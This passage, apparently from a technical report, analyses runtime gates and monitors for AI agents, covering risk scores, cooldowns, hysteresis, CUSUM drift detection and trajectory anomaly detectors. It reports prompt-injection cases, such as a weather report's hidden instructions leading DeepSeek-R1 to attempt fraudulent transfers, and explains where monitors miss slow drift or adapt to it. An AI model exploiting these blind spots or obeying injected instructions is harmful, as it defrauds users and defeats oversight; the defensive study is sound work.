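With request counts, the rule on repeated requests adds 15 points from the third request, so the gate holds requests 3 to 10, which score 50. From the eleventh request, the rule on request rates adds another 20 points, for a score of 70. The gate then denies three requests, and the cooldown blocks all later ones.

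The experiment confirms that a gate with memory can treat the eleventh request differently from the first, but it doesn't show whether the gate should. Every request was valid and nobody labelled any of them as harmful, so the 498 requests that the gate stopped could have been thefts or legitimate payments. The experiment therefore provides neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate.

The version without counts used the same code with every count fixed at zero, so it had to give 500 identical requests the same verdict. A separate test used Open Policy Agent, a widely used policy engine that keeps no record of earlier requests. The engine allowed ten repeated transfers on its own, but denied transfers beyond a limit when the calling program supplied a running count. An existing policy engine can therefore apply these rules if something else keeps the count.

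The gate has to record each request before it scores the next one. If 20 requests arrive together and the gate reads the count before recording any of them, it scores all 20 as the agent's first request. *Agent Control Protocol* therefore requires storage that behaves as if requests arrived one at a time. Its developer also used a model checker, a program that explores the possible states of a formal model, and found no violations of the specified safety properties in about 4.3 billion states. This is good evidence that the rules work as written, but it doesn't show whether they stop the right requests.

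The experiment also froze the clock. All 500 requests had the same timestamp, so none ever dropped out of a counting window and the cooldown never ended. In real use the verdicts would depend on speed. An agent that made one transfer every three minutes would get all 500 approved in 25 hours. At one a minute, the gate would hold all but the first few for review. At one every five seconds, it would begin to deny them after about a minute. (These are calculations from the published rules.)

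The experiment also departed slightly from the specification by recording each request before scoring it, rather than after. With scoring first, the gate would approve three requests, hold eight, deny three and block 486.

### One count per agent or one per context

An early version of the protocol applied its rate limit to everything an agent did. In an experiment designed to expose this weakness, an agent read public data 11 times within a minute, and the gate approved every read. The agent then requested one transfer involving a sensitive resource. If the agent had had a clean record, the request would have scored 50 and gone to a person. The earlier reads added 20 points, so the gate denied the transfer.

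The fix keeps a separate count for each combination of agent, action type and resource. When the developer repeated the experiment, the transfer scored 50 again and went to a person. The gate still denied the agent after 11 requests of the same kind, with a score of 85 in both versions.

The repair changed only the limit on request rates. The gate still adds up an agent's denials across all its work. The specification's reason is that misconduct in one task can be relevant to another. A cooldown also still applies to the whole agent, so three denied transfers stop the invoice agent from checking an account balance for the next five minutes. The specification describes this as a fault and recommends separate cooldowns for unrelated capabilities.

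When a monitor keeps a separate count for each resource, the outcome depends on how "resource" is defined. If it means the company's own bank account, 30 payments to 30 suppliers share one count, and the batch triggers a cooldown. If it means the supplier's account, each payment starts a new count and the batch goes through without penalty, but so would 30 fraudulent payments to 30 different accounts. A low limit on payments to each supplier combined with a much higher limit on payments overall would be safer. The supplier limit would catch the same invoice being paid repeatedly, and the overall limit would cap the damage from an unusual batch.

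If ten copies of the invoice agent follow the same faulty instruction, each copy has its own allowance. The protocol's developer tested groups of one, two, three and five agents with lower limits than usual, and the gate approved exactly two requests per agent before it intervened. At that rate, ten agents would get 20 approvals.

The specification suggests adding a count for each resource across all the agents that use it. This would limit the group's total, but it would also cause more false alarms on resources that many agents have good reason to use, and an agent could lose access because of what another agent did. It also requires shared storage for the counts. For a company with one bank account and ten agents, these drawbacks are probably acceptable for payments but not for balance checks.

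### How past denials change later verdicts

The protocol counts denials over 24 hours, so their effect lasts much longer than a five-minute cooldown. One experiment simulated an agent with four tools. When the agent had a clean record, the scores were 0 for weather lookups, 15 for user profiles, 60 for system audits and 80 for transfers from a restricted account.

The agent began with ten legitimate requests. The gate approved seven weather and profile lookups, held two audits for review and denied one transfer. Injected instructions then led the agent to make eight more requests for transfers and audits. The gate denied two of the transfers, bringing the total to three denials. This started a cooldown that blocked the remaining six requests.

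An hour later, the agent repeated its original ten requests. The cooldown had ended, but the three earlier denials added 15 points to every score. The gate still allowed the weather and profile lookups. The scores for the audits rose from 60 to 75, so the gate denied the audits instead of sending them to a person.

The specification reports no false denials in this experiment, because system audits are a privileged function and are meant to become harder to perform after an attack. That policy may be sensible, but the two audits were part of the legitimate workload, and the gate refused them without human review. If we count them as false denials, the gate wrongly refused two of the ten requests only because of the agent's history, in addition to the transfer that it always refuses.

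One of the three denials behind the penalty was also of a legitimate request, the transfer in the first batch. The same happened in a demonstration with the language model DeepSeek-R1. Hidden instructions in a weather report led the model to attempt two fraudulent transfers, and the gate denied both. The gate then denied a legitimate $50 transfer because the resource had the same classification, and this third denial triggered the cooldown.

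The published rules also imply that the penalty can lead to denials that keep it in place. When the agent repeated its ten requests, the gate denied two audits and a transfer. Those three denials are enough to start another cooldown and renew the 15-point penalty for another day.

This can happen without an attack. Suppose the agent makes the original ten requests once an hour. The gate denies one transfer each hour, so three denials are on record after three hours. In the fourth hour, the penalty applies and the gate denies both audits as well as the transfer, which triggers a cooldown. The same denials and cooldown recur every hour after that (calculated from the published rules). This is another form of the feedback loop from *AgentCap*, and the same remedies apply. The gate could also send a request to a person when the penalty is the only reason to deny it.

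The specification also reports a test of whether the results depend on the exact thresholds of 40 and 70. Its developer ran 20 sample requests at five settings, up to ten points stricter or looser than the default. The gate held or denied 15 requests at the strictest setting, 14 at the default and 12 at the loosest. The false-denial rate was zero at all five settings.

The test found no false denials because of how it defined them. It counted a false denial only if another setting denied a request that the default setting approved. Such a request scores at most 39, so lowering the denial threshold from 70 to 60 could not cause a false denial, whatever the 20 requests contained. The test shows that stricter thresholds send borderline requests to a person before they cause denials, but it doesn't measure how often the gate refuses harmless work. The specification also calls the default a local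 optimum, although loosening the thresholds by five points gave identical results.

### Limits that an agent can never reach

A counting rule can also fail by never taking effect. Suppose a gate adds 5 points for each violation, up to 20 points a day, halves the total every night, and quarantines an agent at 45 points. An agent that gets the maximum every day has 20 points on the first evening, 30 on the second and 35 on the third. Its total approaches 40 but never reaches it, so the gate never quarantines an agent.

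Ordinary software tests can easily miss this mistake. A developer might check that the gate adds points correctly, applies the daily maximum and halves the total at night, and all those tests would pass. A test that runs the worst possible history through the whole rule and checks that the agent ends up in quarantine would catch it.

Under Rivaro's default settings, an agent may never reach the 50 violations required for automatic termination. The product quarantines an agent at 20 violations, blocking all its requests, and restarts the count when the agent is released. That the agent can't reach 50 is an inference from the published settings, and it assumes that blocked requests don't count as violations. If that's right, the 50-violation limit would matter only if an organisation switched off quarantine, raised its threshold or made it less strict.

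The opposite error is to set a limit that an agent always exceeds. Rivaro caps the trust score of an unregistered agent at 25 and treats any score below 30 as critical. Read literally, these settings keep every unregistered agent at the critical level, however well it behaves. A company that wants to exclude unknown agents may intend this, but a simple rule excluding them would be clearer.

In *Agent Control Protocol*, an agent with no denials or other warning signs could read public data any number of times without triggering a review. These reads start at 0 points, and the rules on request rates and repetition add at most 35, which is below the review threshold. This contradicts the specification's claim that repeated behaviour in any context requires human oversight. The limit may still be reasonable for public data, but operators should know about it.

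### Noticing that a gate has stopped intervening

A gate with reachable limits can still become useless if the information it needs is missing. Suppose an update to the invoice system removes the labels that mark accounts as sensitive and requests as coming from outside the network. The gate still applies its rules correctly, but every request now looks safe. Its log shows no denials, which an operator could mistake for a sign that everything is fine.

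The protocol detects this by tracking a boundary activation rate, the share of recent decisions in which the gate held or denied a request. By default it uses the last 40 decisions and raises an alarm if the rate falls below 10%. A second alarm compares the older and newer halves of those decisions, so it can warn while the rate is still falling.

In a test with 20 requests, the gate approved six, held seven and denied seven, a boundary activation rate of 70%. The developer then replaced the risk information in every request with the lowest values, and the rate fell to zero. When he made the change gradually over five batches, the alarm for a falling rate went off at the second batch, when the overall rate was still 57%, while the 10% alarm went off only at the fifth.

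The rate can also drop because the agent's work has become safer, or because an adversary has learned to stay within the rules, so an alarm is only a reason for the operator to investigate.

The more practical problem is that ordinary work produces far fewer interventions than this test. The gate in the earlier example flagged 7.8% of 1,000 payments, so its rate would be below 10% in about 62% of 40-decision windows even with nothing wrong. A gate that flagged 2% would be below 10% in 99% of windows. Both figures assume that decisions are independent. An operator would need to set the alarm relative to the gate's normal rate, and use a window much longer than 40 decisions for a gate that rarely intervenes.

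The published detection probability is also slightly too high. The specification gives a 95% chance of an alarm in one window if the gate still intervenes in 5% of decisions. The 95% includes windows with exactly four interventions, which is 10% and so not below the limit. Without those windows, the chance is 86%.

A more direct check is to send the gate requests it should refuse, and the specification provides a way to do this without carrying them out. In the same test, the developer created three risky variations of each of the 20 requests, and the gate denied all 60. This confirmed that the rules still worked, but the gate was then approving every real request because the risk information was missing. The test requests contained that information and went straight to the gate, so they could not reveal the problem.

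For the invoice agent, the company should therefore create a fake invoice with a new account number and an address outside the network, and enter it where real ones arrive. The request then passes through the same software as an ordinary payment before it reaches the gate. If the gate approves it, the company knows something on that path has failed. The bank connection must be a dummy for this test, or the company may pay the fake invoice.

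## How threshold rules respond to sudden and to gradual decline

An agent can get worse without committing any violation that a gate would count. It may misread slightly more invoices each week, or a model update may make it erratic overnight. A gate that tracks a score for the agent's condition can respond to both gradual and sudden decline, but many rules detect only one.

### A score that hovers near the threshold

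*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026), a design for revoking agents' permissions, withdraws all of an agent's capabilities when its trust score drops below 0.4. Its developers have not yet tested other thresholds. Suppose a gate used this rule and also restored the capabilities whenever the score returned to 0.4. If the invoice agent's score averaged 0.4 and random errors pushed it up or down at each check, the agent would lose or regain its capabilities at about half of all checks. A session with 200 checks would have about 100 such changes, each of which could interrupt a payment.

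The usual solution is hysteresis, setting the threshold for restoration higher than the one for restriction. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the gate restores capabilities only at 0.46, a score averaging 0.40 will reach the upper threshold about once in 740 checks. The agent soon loses its capabilities and then stays restricted for several sessions. The telecom proposal's thresholds of 70 and 80 work the same way. *AgentCap*'s trust score is less likely to flip back and forth, because an anomaly lowers it much more than a normal outcome raises it.

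*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) applies hysteresis to agents' decisions in general. An agent reverses its last decision only if doing so improves its objective by at least a margin h. The idea comes from control theory, where switching too quickly between stable regimes can make a system unstable. The margin needs calibration because random errors still cause reversals if it is too small, and an agent that has recovered stays restricted if it is too large.

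### Restricting at once and restoring slowly

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* tests a rule that treats falling and rising scores differently. The rule, called the Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), starts from a readiness score:

g = 0.5T + 0.3S − 0.2R.

T is trust, S is the stability of the agent's operation and R is the risk of the current context, each between 0 and 1. Five cutoffs, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into authority levels from 0 to 5. An agent with trust and stability each at 0.9 and risk at 0.1 has a score of 0.70, which supports level 4.

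In each interval, TRAP applies the first of these rules that fits:

- If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, authority falls at once to the level that the new score supports, unless it is already lower.
- If the score is at least 0.05 above the upper edge of the agent's current level, the interval counts towards restoration. After three such intervals in a row, authority rises by one level.
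- Otherwise authority stays the same, and the count starts again from zero.

An agent's authority can fall several levels at once, whereas a tool in the system Sharma and colleagues propose moves down one state at a time. An agent can never reach level 5, the top level, because rising from level 4 takes a score of 0.85 and the formula can't give more than 0.80.

TRAP's developers simulated 100 runs of 100 intervals each. Trust and stability dropped suddenly and risk rose at interval 40, and recovery began at interval 60. A random generator produced all the signals. The simulation used no language model, and its authority levels had no permissions attached.

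The same runs tested four rival policies. A static policy never changed the agent's authority. A second policy applied TRAP's rule to trust alone, and a third applied it to risk alone. The fourth, the symmetric policy, used the same readiness score as TRAP but required three observations in a row to lower authority as well as to raise it. It lowered authority only if the score was more than 0.05 below the lower edge of the current level.

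| Policy | Intervals until first restriction | Intervals until first rise in recovery | Share of rises granted during the decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0 | 10.7 | 0% |
| Symmetric | 2.0 | 17.1 | 0% |
| Trust only | 0 | 15.1 | 1% |
| Risk only | 0 | 2.3 | 24% |

The symmetric policy has a delay of two intervals because it is defined to act on the third low observation, which comes two intervals after the first. The risk-only policy did badly because the simulation drew a new risk value in every interval, so a chance run of low values could raise the agent's authority during the decline.

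TRAP's faster recovery is less impressive than it looks, because the measure stops at the first increase in authority and both policies grant that increase under the same conditions. TRAP probably granted it sooner because it had cut authority further. For example, a score of 0.32 supports level 1, and TRAP moves the agent there at once. The symmetric policy stops at level 2, because the score must fall below 0.30 before it lowers the agent any further. The first increase then requires a score of 0.40 under TRAP and 0.55 under the symmetric policy (calculated from the published rules). The paired results fit this explanation, with TRAP raising authority earlier in 34 of 99 runs, at the same time in 65 and later in none. The developers did not measure how long either policy took to restore the agent's original level.

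The experiment also can't show whether 0.10 is the right size of drop to react to. Thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave the same restriction and recovery times, because the simulated drop lowered the score by at least 0.19 before random noise (calculated from the published settings). Increasing the restoration margin from 0.03 to 0.07 did delay the first rise, from 9.2 to 12.6 intervals.

### The same decline in smaller steps

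Now suppose the score falls from 0.70 to 0.16 in six steps of 0.09. The levels below are calculated from the published rules.

| Step | Score | Level the score supports | Level under TRAP | Level under the symmetric policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

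TRAP never restricts the agent, because no single step lowers the score by more than 0.10. If the whole fall of 0.54 had come at once, TRAP would have cut authority to level 0 immediately. The symmetric policy reacts late and then moves down one level at a time. If the score stays at 0.16, the policy reaches level 1 at step 10 and stops there, because dropping to level 0 requires a score below 0.15.

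The TRAP paper tests this weakness by spreading the same total simulated decline over 5, 10 or 20 intervals. It counts how many of the 20 intervals between the start of the decline and the start of the recovery left the agent with more authority than its score supported.

| Policy | Sudden drop | Over 5 intervals | Over 10 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Symmetric | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
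| Static | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP restricted authority in only four of the 100 runs when the decline took five intervals, and in none when it took longer. Those four runs happened to include a one-step drop of more than 0.10. For the two slower declines, TRAP did no better than the policy that never changed anything. TRAP's figures improve with longer declines only because the score takes longer to fall below the level the agent holds. The symmetric policy gave too much authority about half the time at every speed of decline, partly because its margin lets an agent keep a level when its score is slightly too low.

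The problem is that TRAP's restriction rule compares each score only with the one before it. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) describes a similar problem with changes to an agent's software. An agent might make two permitted changes, adding a software component and then changing a configuration, that together open a network connection beyond its authority. The paper therefore proposes, among other safeguards, a ceiling on the agent's authority that stays fixed from the original grant.

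### Same condition, different authority

With hysteresis, whether an agent is restricted when its score lies between the two thresholds depends on whether the score fell or rose into that range. This path dependence is the tradeoff for preventing constant switching, and its effect can be large in TRAP.

An agent with trust of 0.68, stability of 0.76 and risk of 0.16 has a score of 0.536, which supports level 3. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* reports an experiment in which two agents reached exactly this condition through different histories, and one held level 0 while the other held level 3. The gap was three levels in all 50 conditions tested. The experiment used histories designed to produce different levels, so it shows that such gaps can occur but not how often they do. In ordinary simulated runs, about half of the recurring conditions appeared with two or more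 authority levels, although part of that comes from levels persisting within a single run.

At a score of 0.536, the level-0 agent would rise to level 1 after three intervals and to level 2 after three more, but it could not reach level 3, which requires 0.55. An agent that had declined slowly from 0.70 to 0.536 would still hold level 4. If both scores stayed at 0.536, the agents would remain two levels apart (calculated from the published rules).

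The gap also gives the wrong agent more access. If payments require level 3, the agent that has been getting worse can pay suppliers, while the improving one can't. An operator looking only at the current scores couldn't explain the difference, so the gate's log needs to record when and why each level last changed.

### Adding up small declines

TRAP's developers suggest keeping the immediate restriction and adding a second trigger, which they have not tested, based on how low the score is. A simple version would cut authority to the level the score supports once the score had been below the current level's lower edge for three intervals in a row. In the six-step example, this would reduce authority to level 2 at step 3 and to level 0 at step 6.

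A count of consecutive intervals below a threshold restarts after one slightly better observation. For example, if an agent's score alternates between 0.66 and 0.57, its average is well below the edge of level 4. But the score never stays below that edge for three intervals in a row and never drops by more than 0.10, so neither the count trigger nor the sudden-drop trigger would react.

The standard way to catch slow or irregular declines is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for monitoring industrial processes. Instead of counting the violations in a window, it adds up how far each observation falls short of a reference value. For a score gₙ it computes

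Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + reference − allowance − gₙ)

and signals when Cₙ exceeds a limit. The allowance makes the test ignore small shortfalls. Taking the maximum with zero means that a long good record can't build up credit to offset a later decline.

With a reference of 0.70, an allowance of 0.05 and a limit of 0.3, the sum in the six-step example rises from 0 to 0.04, then 0.17, then 0.39. The test therefore signals at the third step, when the score is 0.43 and TRAP still grants level 4. The alternating score triggers a signal at the tenth observation. If the score falls by only 0.01 a step, the signal comes at step 13, when the score is 0.57. An agent whose score settles at 0.66 never triggers a signal, because 0.66 is only 0.04 below the reference, which is less than the allowance.

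A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. The next table assumes that a healthy agent's score averages 0.70 and varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its figures come from a standard approximation for independent, normally distributed observations.

| Limit | Average observations until a false alarm | Average observations to detect a lasting fall to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
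| 0.3 | 120 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 940 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 19,000 | 16 |

With a limit of 0.3, the invoice agent would average more than one false alarm in a session of 200 observations. Raising the limit to 0.8 makes false alarms about 160 times rarer, while detection takes less than three times as long. With the same random variation, the score would drop by more than 0.10 between consecutive intervals about 24% of the time, so TRAP's restriction rule would often react to noise.

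*Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026) gives a theoretical basis for the favourable trade-off between false alarms and delay. It considers a version of the test that adds up log-likelihood ratios, which measure how much better each observation fits the changed behaviour than the normal one. The average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. Doubling the limit from 5 to 10 about doubles the delay, but raises the guaranteed average time between false alarms from 148 observations to about 22,000. Moustakides proved in 1986 that this version has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given false-alarm rate.

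That proof assumes that the monitor's designer knows how the observations behave before and after the change. If the designer models them poorly, the test can be slow. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a version based on a badly fitting statistical model took 41 tokens to detect that a language model had begun to make things up, far longer than the theoretical minimum. *Trivium* (2026), which uses the test in a system that manages agents' memory, states explicitly that its guarantee covers only changes that shift the monitored quantity by some minimum amount.

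A signal also does not determine what the gate should do next. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists recalibration, a fallback system, an audit, human review and the suspension of a single feature as possible responses. If the invoice agent declines slowly, a natural first response would be to cut its authority to the level its current score supports, followed by a review of the cause.

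### When the baseline moves

The reference of 0.70 describes the agent's earlier behaviour, so if normal behaviour changes for a legitimate reason, a fixed reference produces false alarms. Suppose suppliers adopt a new invoice format and the agent's score settles at 0.62, although its payments are as reliable as before. The sum then grows by 0.03 per observation, and if the gate resets it after each signal, the test raises a false alarm every 11 observations.

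Updating the reference automatically stops these alarms but can hide a real decline. If the reference is the average of the last five scores and the score falls by 0.01 a step, each score is only 0.03 below the reference, which is within the allowance of 0.05. The score can therefore fall from 0.70 to 0.16 over 54 steps without an alarm. With the fixed reference, the alarm came at step 13.

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, tested fixed and moving alarm limits on five simulated agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents asked each other questions and stored the answers, and the correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that kept their old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on those ten questions, so the agents needed to keep learning. The monitor summarised the whole group's behaviour as one number per step. Limits set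 from steps 100 to 300 repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents continued to learn. Limits based on the most recent 200 steps mostly avoided these false alarms.

But the moving limits also adjusted to lasting changes. Helm and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, a monitor of this kind is no more likely than usual to raise an alarm once a shift has lasted for a full window, because the new behaviour has become the baseline. They extend the argument to the cumulative-sum test when its reference comes from recent data, and show that sufficiently slow deliberate changes can also go undetected. They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and still detect every harmful drift.

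Adjusting the limit instead of the reference can also make a detector less sensitive during a real decline. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) describes a cumulative-sum detector that adjusts its limit to hold the long-run share of false alarms at a chosen level. If a real decline caused more alarms, such a detector could raise its limit as if those alarms were false.

A reviewer could approve each change to the invoice agent's reference. When the new invoice format arrives, the reviewer would check a sample of payments and then lower the reference to 0.62. An unexplained fall to 0.62 would still trigger alarms. This takes work at every legitimate change and relies on the reviewer to recognise which changes are legitimate.

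### Tests on agents and long dialogues

Xie argues in a position piece without experiments that change detection should become a central tool for monitoring deployed language models. Some recent systems already use change detection. *Many Steps into One* (2026), for example, uses a cumulative-sum test to decide when an agent should stop relying on a reused memory. Experiments so far suggest that the test works much better on sudden changes than on slow ones.

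*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests monitors on 2,823 agent runs. The main monitor learns from healthy runs to predict an agent's next step and adds up its prediction errors. On four of five sets of runs, it caught between 66% and 86% of abrupt changes of goal. Every monitor that measured how unexpected individual steps were missed slow goal drift. An agent that drifts slowly remains predictable from its own recent behaviour, so there is little error to add up, although adding up errors should otherwise help with gradual change. TRAP has the same weakness for a similar reason.

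The baseline also depends on the model. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on Qwen2.5 runs and then used it on Llama 3.1 runs, it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on Llama runs made it useful again. A company that changes the model behind its invoice agent therefore has to collect new healthy runs before it has a reliable baseline.

Performance sometimes starts to decline before the monitor has a baseline. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) tested three language models on 100-turn dialogues in which they had to track budgets, stock and similar information. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not get harder. A monitor that sets its baseline from the first 20 or 30 turns would build the decline into that baseline.

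In another version, the models received a correct summary of the current state at every turn. This removed the early collapse, so Şenol could test whether a cumulative-sum detector picked up planned increases in difficulty. Within 33 turns, it detected 6 of 18 increases for Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. The set-up partly explains the low counts, because the detector could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some increases came at turn 34. A redesigned detector caught 14 of 18 for Llama but also raised false alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues in which the difficulty stayed the same.

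These detectors had access to the correct answers, which a company running an agent usually doesn't have. The substitutes Şenol tried gave no reliable warning. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 61% to 8%, the similarity in wording between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98, so a trust score that rewards similar wording would have gone up. Agreement between the answers in those replies fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly and long after most of the accuracy was gone. Şenol suggests that a model that has settled on a wrong account of the situation can keep reasoning from it coherently.

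Even when the correct answers are known, a single dialogue provides little evidence. In simulations that started from 80% accuracy, the smallest drop that could be detected reliably was about 50 percentage points with one dialogue, 20 with six pooled dialogues, and 10 with 18. A company with many copies of the invoice agent could also pool their scores to catch a fault that affects all of them, such as a bad model update. But if only one copy in 18 gets worse, even a 50-point drop lowers the pooled average by less than 3 points.

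## How well anomaly detectors tell harmful runs from ordinary ones

A change detector can show that an agent's behaviour has shifted, but not that the new behaviour is harmful. Sommer and Paxson (2010) raised the same problem for computer networks in *Outside the Closed World*, which asked why so few network operators used any of the many anomaly detectors that researchers had published. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its training examples, as a spam filter does after training on both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector is trained only on ordinary traffic and flags everything else. That works only if the training data cover every kind of ordinary behaviour, and network traffic is too varied for that. When the detector flags something, the operator still has to work out whether it is an attack or merely new.

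Detectors also flag harmless runs, because harmful behaviour can consist entirely of ordinary steps. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector meant to catch agents leaking information from their stored memory by looking for those that recalled something and then sent a message. It flagged 41.2% of 4,160 sessions, run with 13 models, in which the agents did only legitimate work, such as recalling a deadline and emailing it to their team. A leak and a status email consist of the same operations and differ only in the recipient's address, which the detector ignored by design.

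Better detectors raise fewer false alarms, but can give them very high probabilities. *DriftNet* (2026), a model trained on labelled examples of hijacked runs, raised 14 false alarms in one test and gave 12 of them a probability above 0.99. Raising the alarm threshold to 0.9 would have removed at most two of them. Some of the flagged agents had opened an outside website and extracted its links. Others had applied security patches, run clean-up commands or inspected logs, which an intruder might also do.

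### What each detector treats as normal

Detectors for agents differ in what they compare a run with.

| Detector | What it treats as normal | What it outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Action rules | anything that matches no listed pattern | a match or no match |
| Statistical baseline | the usual range of some quantity, such as calls per run | distance from the usual value |
| Sequence model | the order of steps in past runs | how badly it predicts or reconstructs the new run |
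| Learned automaton | the transitions between steps in past runs | how improbable the new transitions are |
| Language-model judge | actions that appear to serve the user's request | a verdict or a score, often with a reason |

Detection also depends on which parts of a call the detector reads. Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent a copy of the paper supplier's invoice with a different account number. A rule that flags new accounts will flag the payment. A baseline for payment amounts will not, since the amount is typical. A sequence model or automaton that reads only tool names will not flag it either, because the agent calls the usual tools in the usual order. A judge that reads the account number may still approve the payment, because the user did ask the agent to pay this supplier and the judge cannot check whose account it is.

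An automaton is the easiest of the learned detectors to follow by hand. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, reduce each step of a run to a short label, such as "search" or "edit". The automaton has one state for each label, plus a starting state, so its current state is simply the agent's last action. From past runs, it counts how often each action followed each state. The estimated probability of action *a* in state *q* is

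(number of times *a* followed *q* + 1) / (number of actions that followed *q* + number of labels).

Adding 1 gives a nonzero probability to an action that has never followed *q*. The surprise of a step, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability.

Suppose the invoice agent has five labels, and that after 100 past purchase order lookups, its next step was to check the account balance 90 times and never to pay. (The counts are invented.) After a lookup, a balance check then has a probability of 91/105 and a surprise of 0.2 bits, while an immediate payment has a probability of 1/105 and a surprise of 6.7 bits. The detector would detect that the agent had skipped the balance check, but it would score a payment to the fraudster's account as ordinary if the agent had checked the balance first.

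Cho and colleagues built automata from 12 public datasets of agent runs. The automata had between 7 and 43 states, and each took about a tenth of a second or less to build. The simplest check is how much of a new run follows transitions already in the automaton. On the datasets with known outcomes, this check predicted success or failure no better than guessing. Failed runs used the same transitions as successful ones, so detecting failure required finer measures, such as how improbable a run's transitions were on average or how often the agent looped.

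### Steps that are out of place

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tried three ways of representing a run. The first converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged the embeddings over the run. One odd step in a run of ten therefore contributes only a tenth of the average. Three standard anomaly detectors applied to these averages reached F1 scores of 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), with a maximum of 1. Flagging every run in the test would have given an F1 of 0.63 (calculated from the published counts), which is higher than two of the three detectors' scores.

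The second method, which ignored the order of the steps, trained a model to match each run with its task description and reached about 0.82. The final model, Trajectory Guard, reads the steps in order and condenses them into one vector. Advani trained it to place that vector close to the run's own task and far from other tasks, and to reconstruct the original steps from it. A poor match suggests the wrong plan for the task, and a poor reconstruction suggests a badly formed plan. Its F1 was 0.88 on one source of runs, 0.94 on the other and 0.92 overall. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5% of normal runs.

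The best language-model judge in the comparison, Gemini Flash 1.5, did slightly better at 0.95, but took about 600 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for Trajectory Guard. That difference matters for a gate that rechecks a run at every call. However, Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, because it fits every run into a vector of the same size.

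These scores measure how well the model finds steps that don't belong. To create the anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three wrong steps into good runs. In one example, an agent managing a customer's phone plan also makes a pointless but harmless check for scheduled maintenance on a phone mast. The inserted steps also make the bad runs longer, which may account for part of the result. The comparison includes no detector that uses length alone to test this.

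Advani also tested Trajectory Guard on two outside collections, one of security tests and one of failures in multi-agent systems. It flagged 86% of the runs in the first and 92% in the second. Neither collection contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100% on both. The results show that the model recognises failures it was not built around, but they don't measure how many false alarms it would raise in the same settings.

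In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set of 63,484 runs, half of them anomalous. They altered one step of a correct run and had a language model continue from there. This is more realistic than inserting a stray step, because one error often leads to others. It also labels exactly where the run went wrong. People who checked 500 of the runs agreed with the labelled anomaly type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

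Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide whether a run was anomalous and to identify the first bad step.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Correct step identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without special training | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

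Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if the model gave the right step number and described the error in words similar to the true description. Liu and colleagues added the second condition after finding that models often guessed the step number without having found the error.

TrajAD detected anomalies in simulated physical environments nearly as well when all such tasks were left out of its training, with a macro-F1 of 83.1%. However, the share of error steps it identified correctly fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. The system is meant to halt the agent and return it to the point just before the error, so if it identifies the wrong step, the agent may repeat good work or continue from a state that already contains the error.

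About a third of TrajAD's anomalies are runs that reach the right result with unnecessary steps. A run in which an invoice agent checks the balance twice before a large payment would be included, although a company might want the extra check. If a gate counted each such alert as a violation, a careful agent would gradually lose its permissions. TrajAD's output is more useful for deciding when to restart a run than how far to trust an agent.

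### Why a lift of 1.02 means very little

Cho and colleagues turned their automata into a runtime monitor that stops an agent when it seems to be making no progress. They tested it mainly on runs of SWE-agent, a system that repairs software, and 84.3% of the test runs had failed. The monitor applied one rule to how repetitive a run was and another to how many different states the agent had visited. It flagged 95.5% of the failing runs with a precision of 85.9%, on average about a third of the way through.

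A monitor that flagged every run would do about as well as this detector. Its precision would equal the failure rate, 84.3%, compared with 85.9% for the detector. The detector's lift, which is its precision divided by the failure rate, is therefore only 1.02. An alert raises the estimated chance of failure by 1.6 percentage points, which is too little to be useful. Flagging every run would even have a slightly higher F1, 0.914 compared with 0.904, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge.

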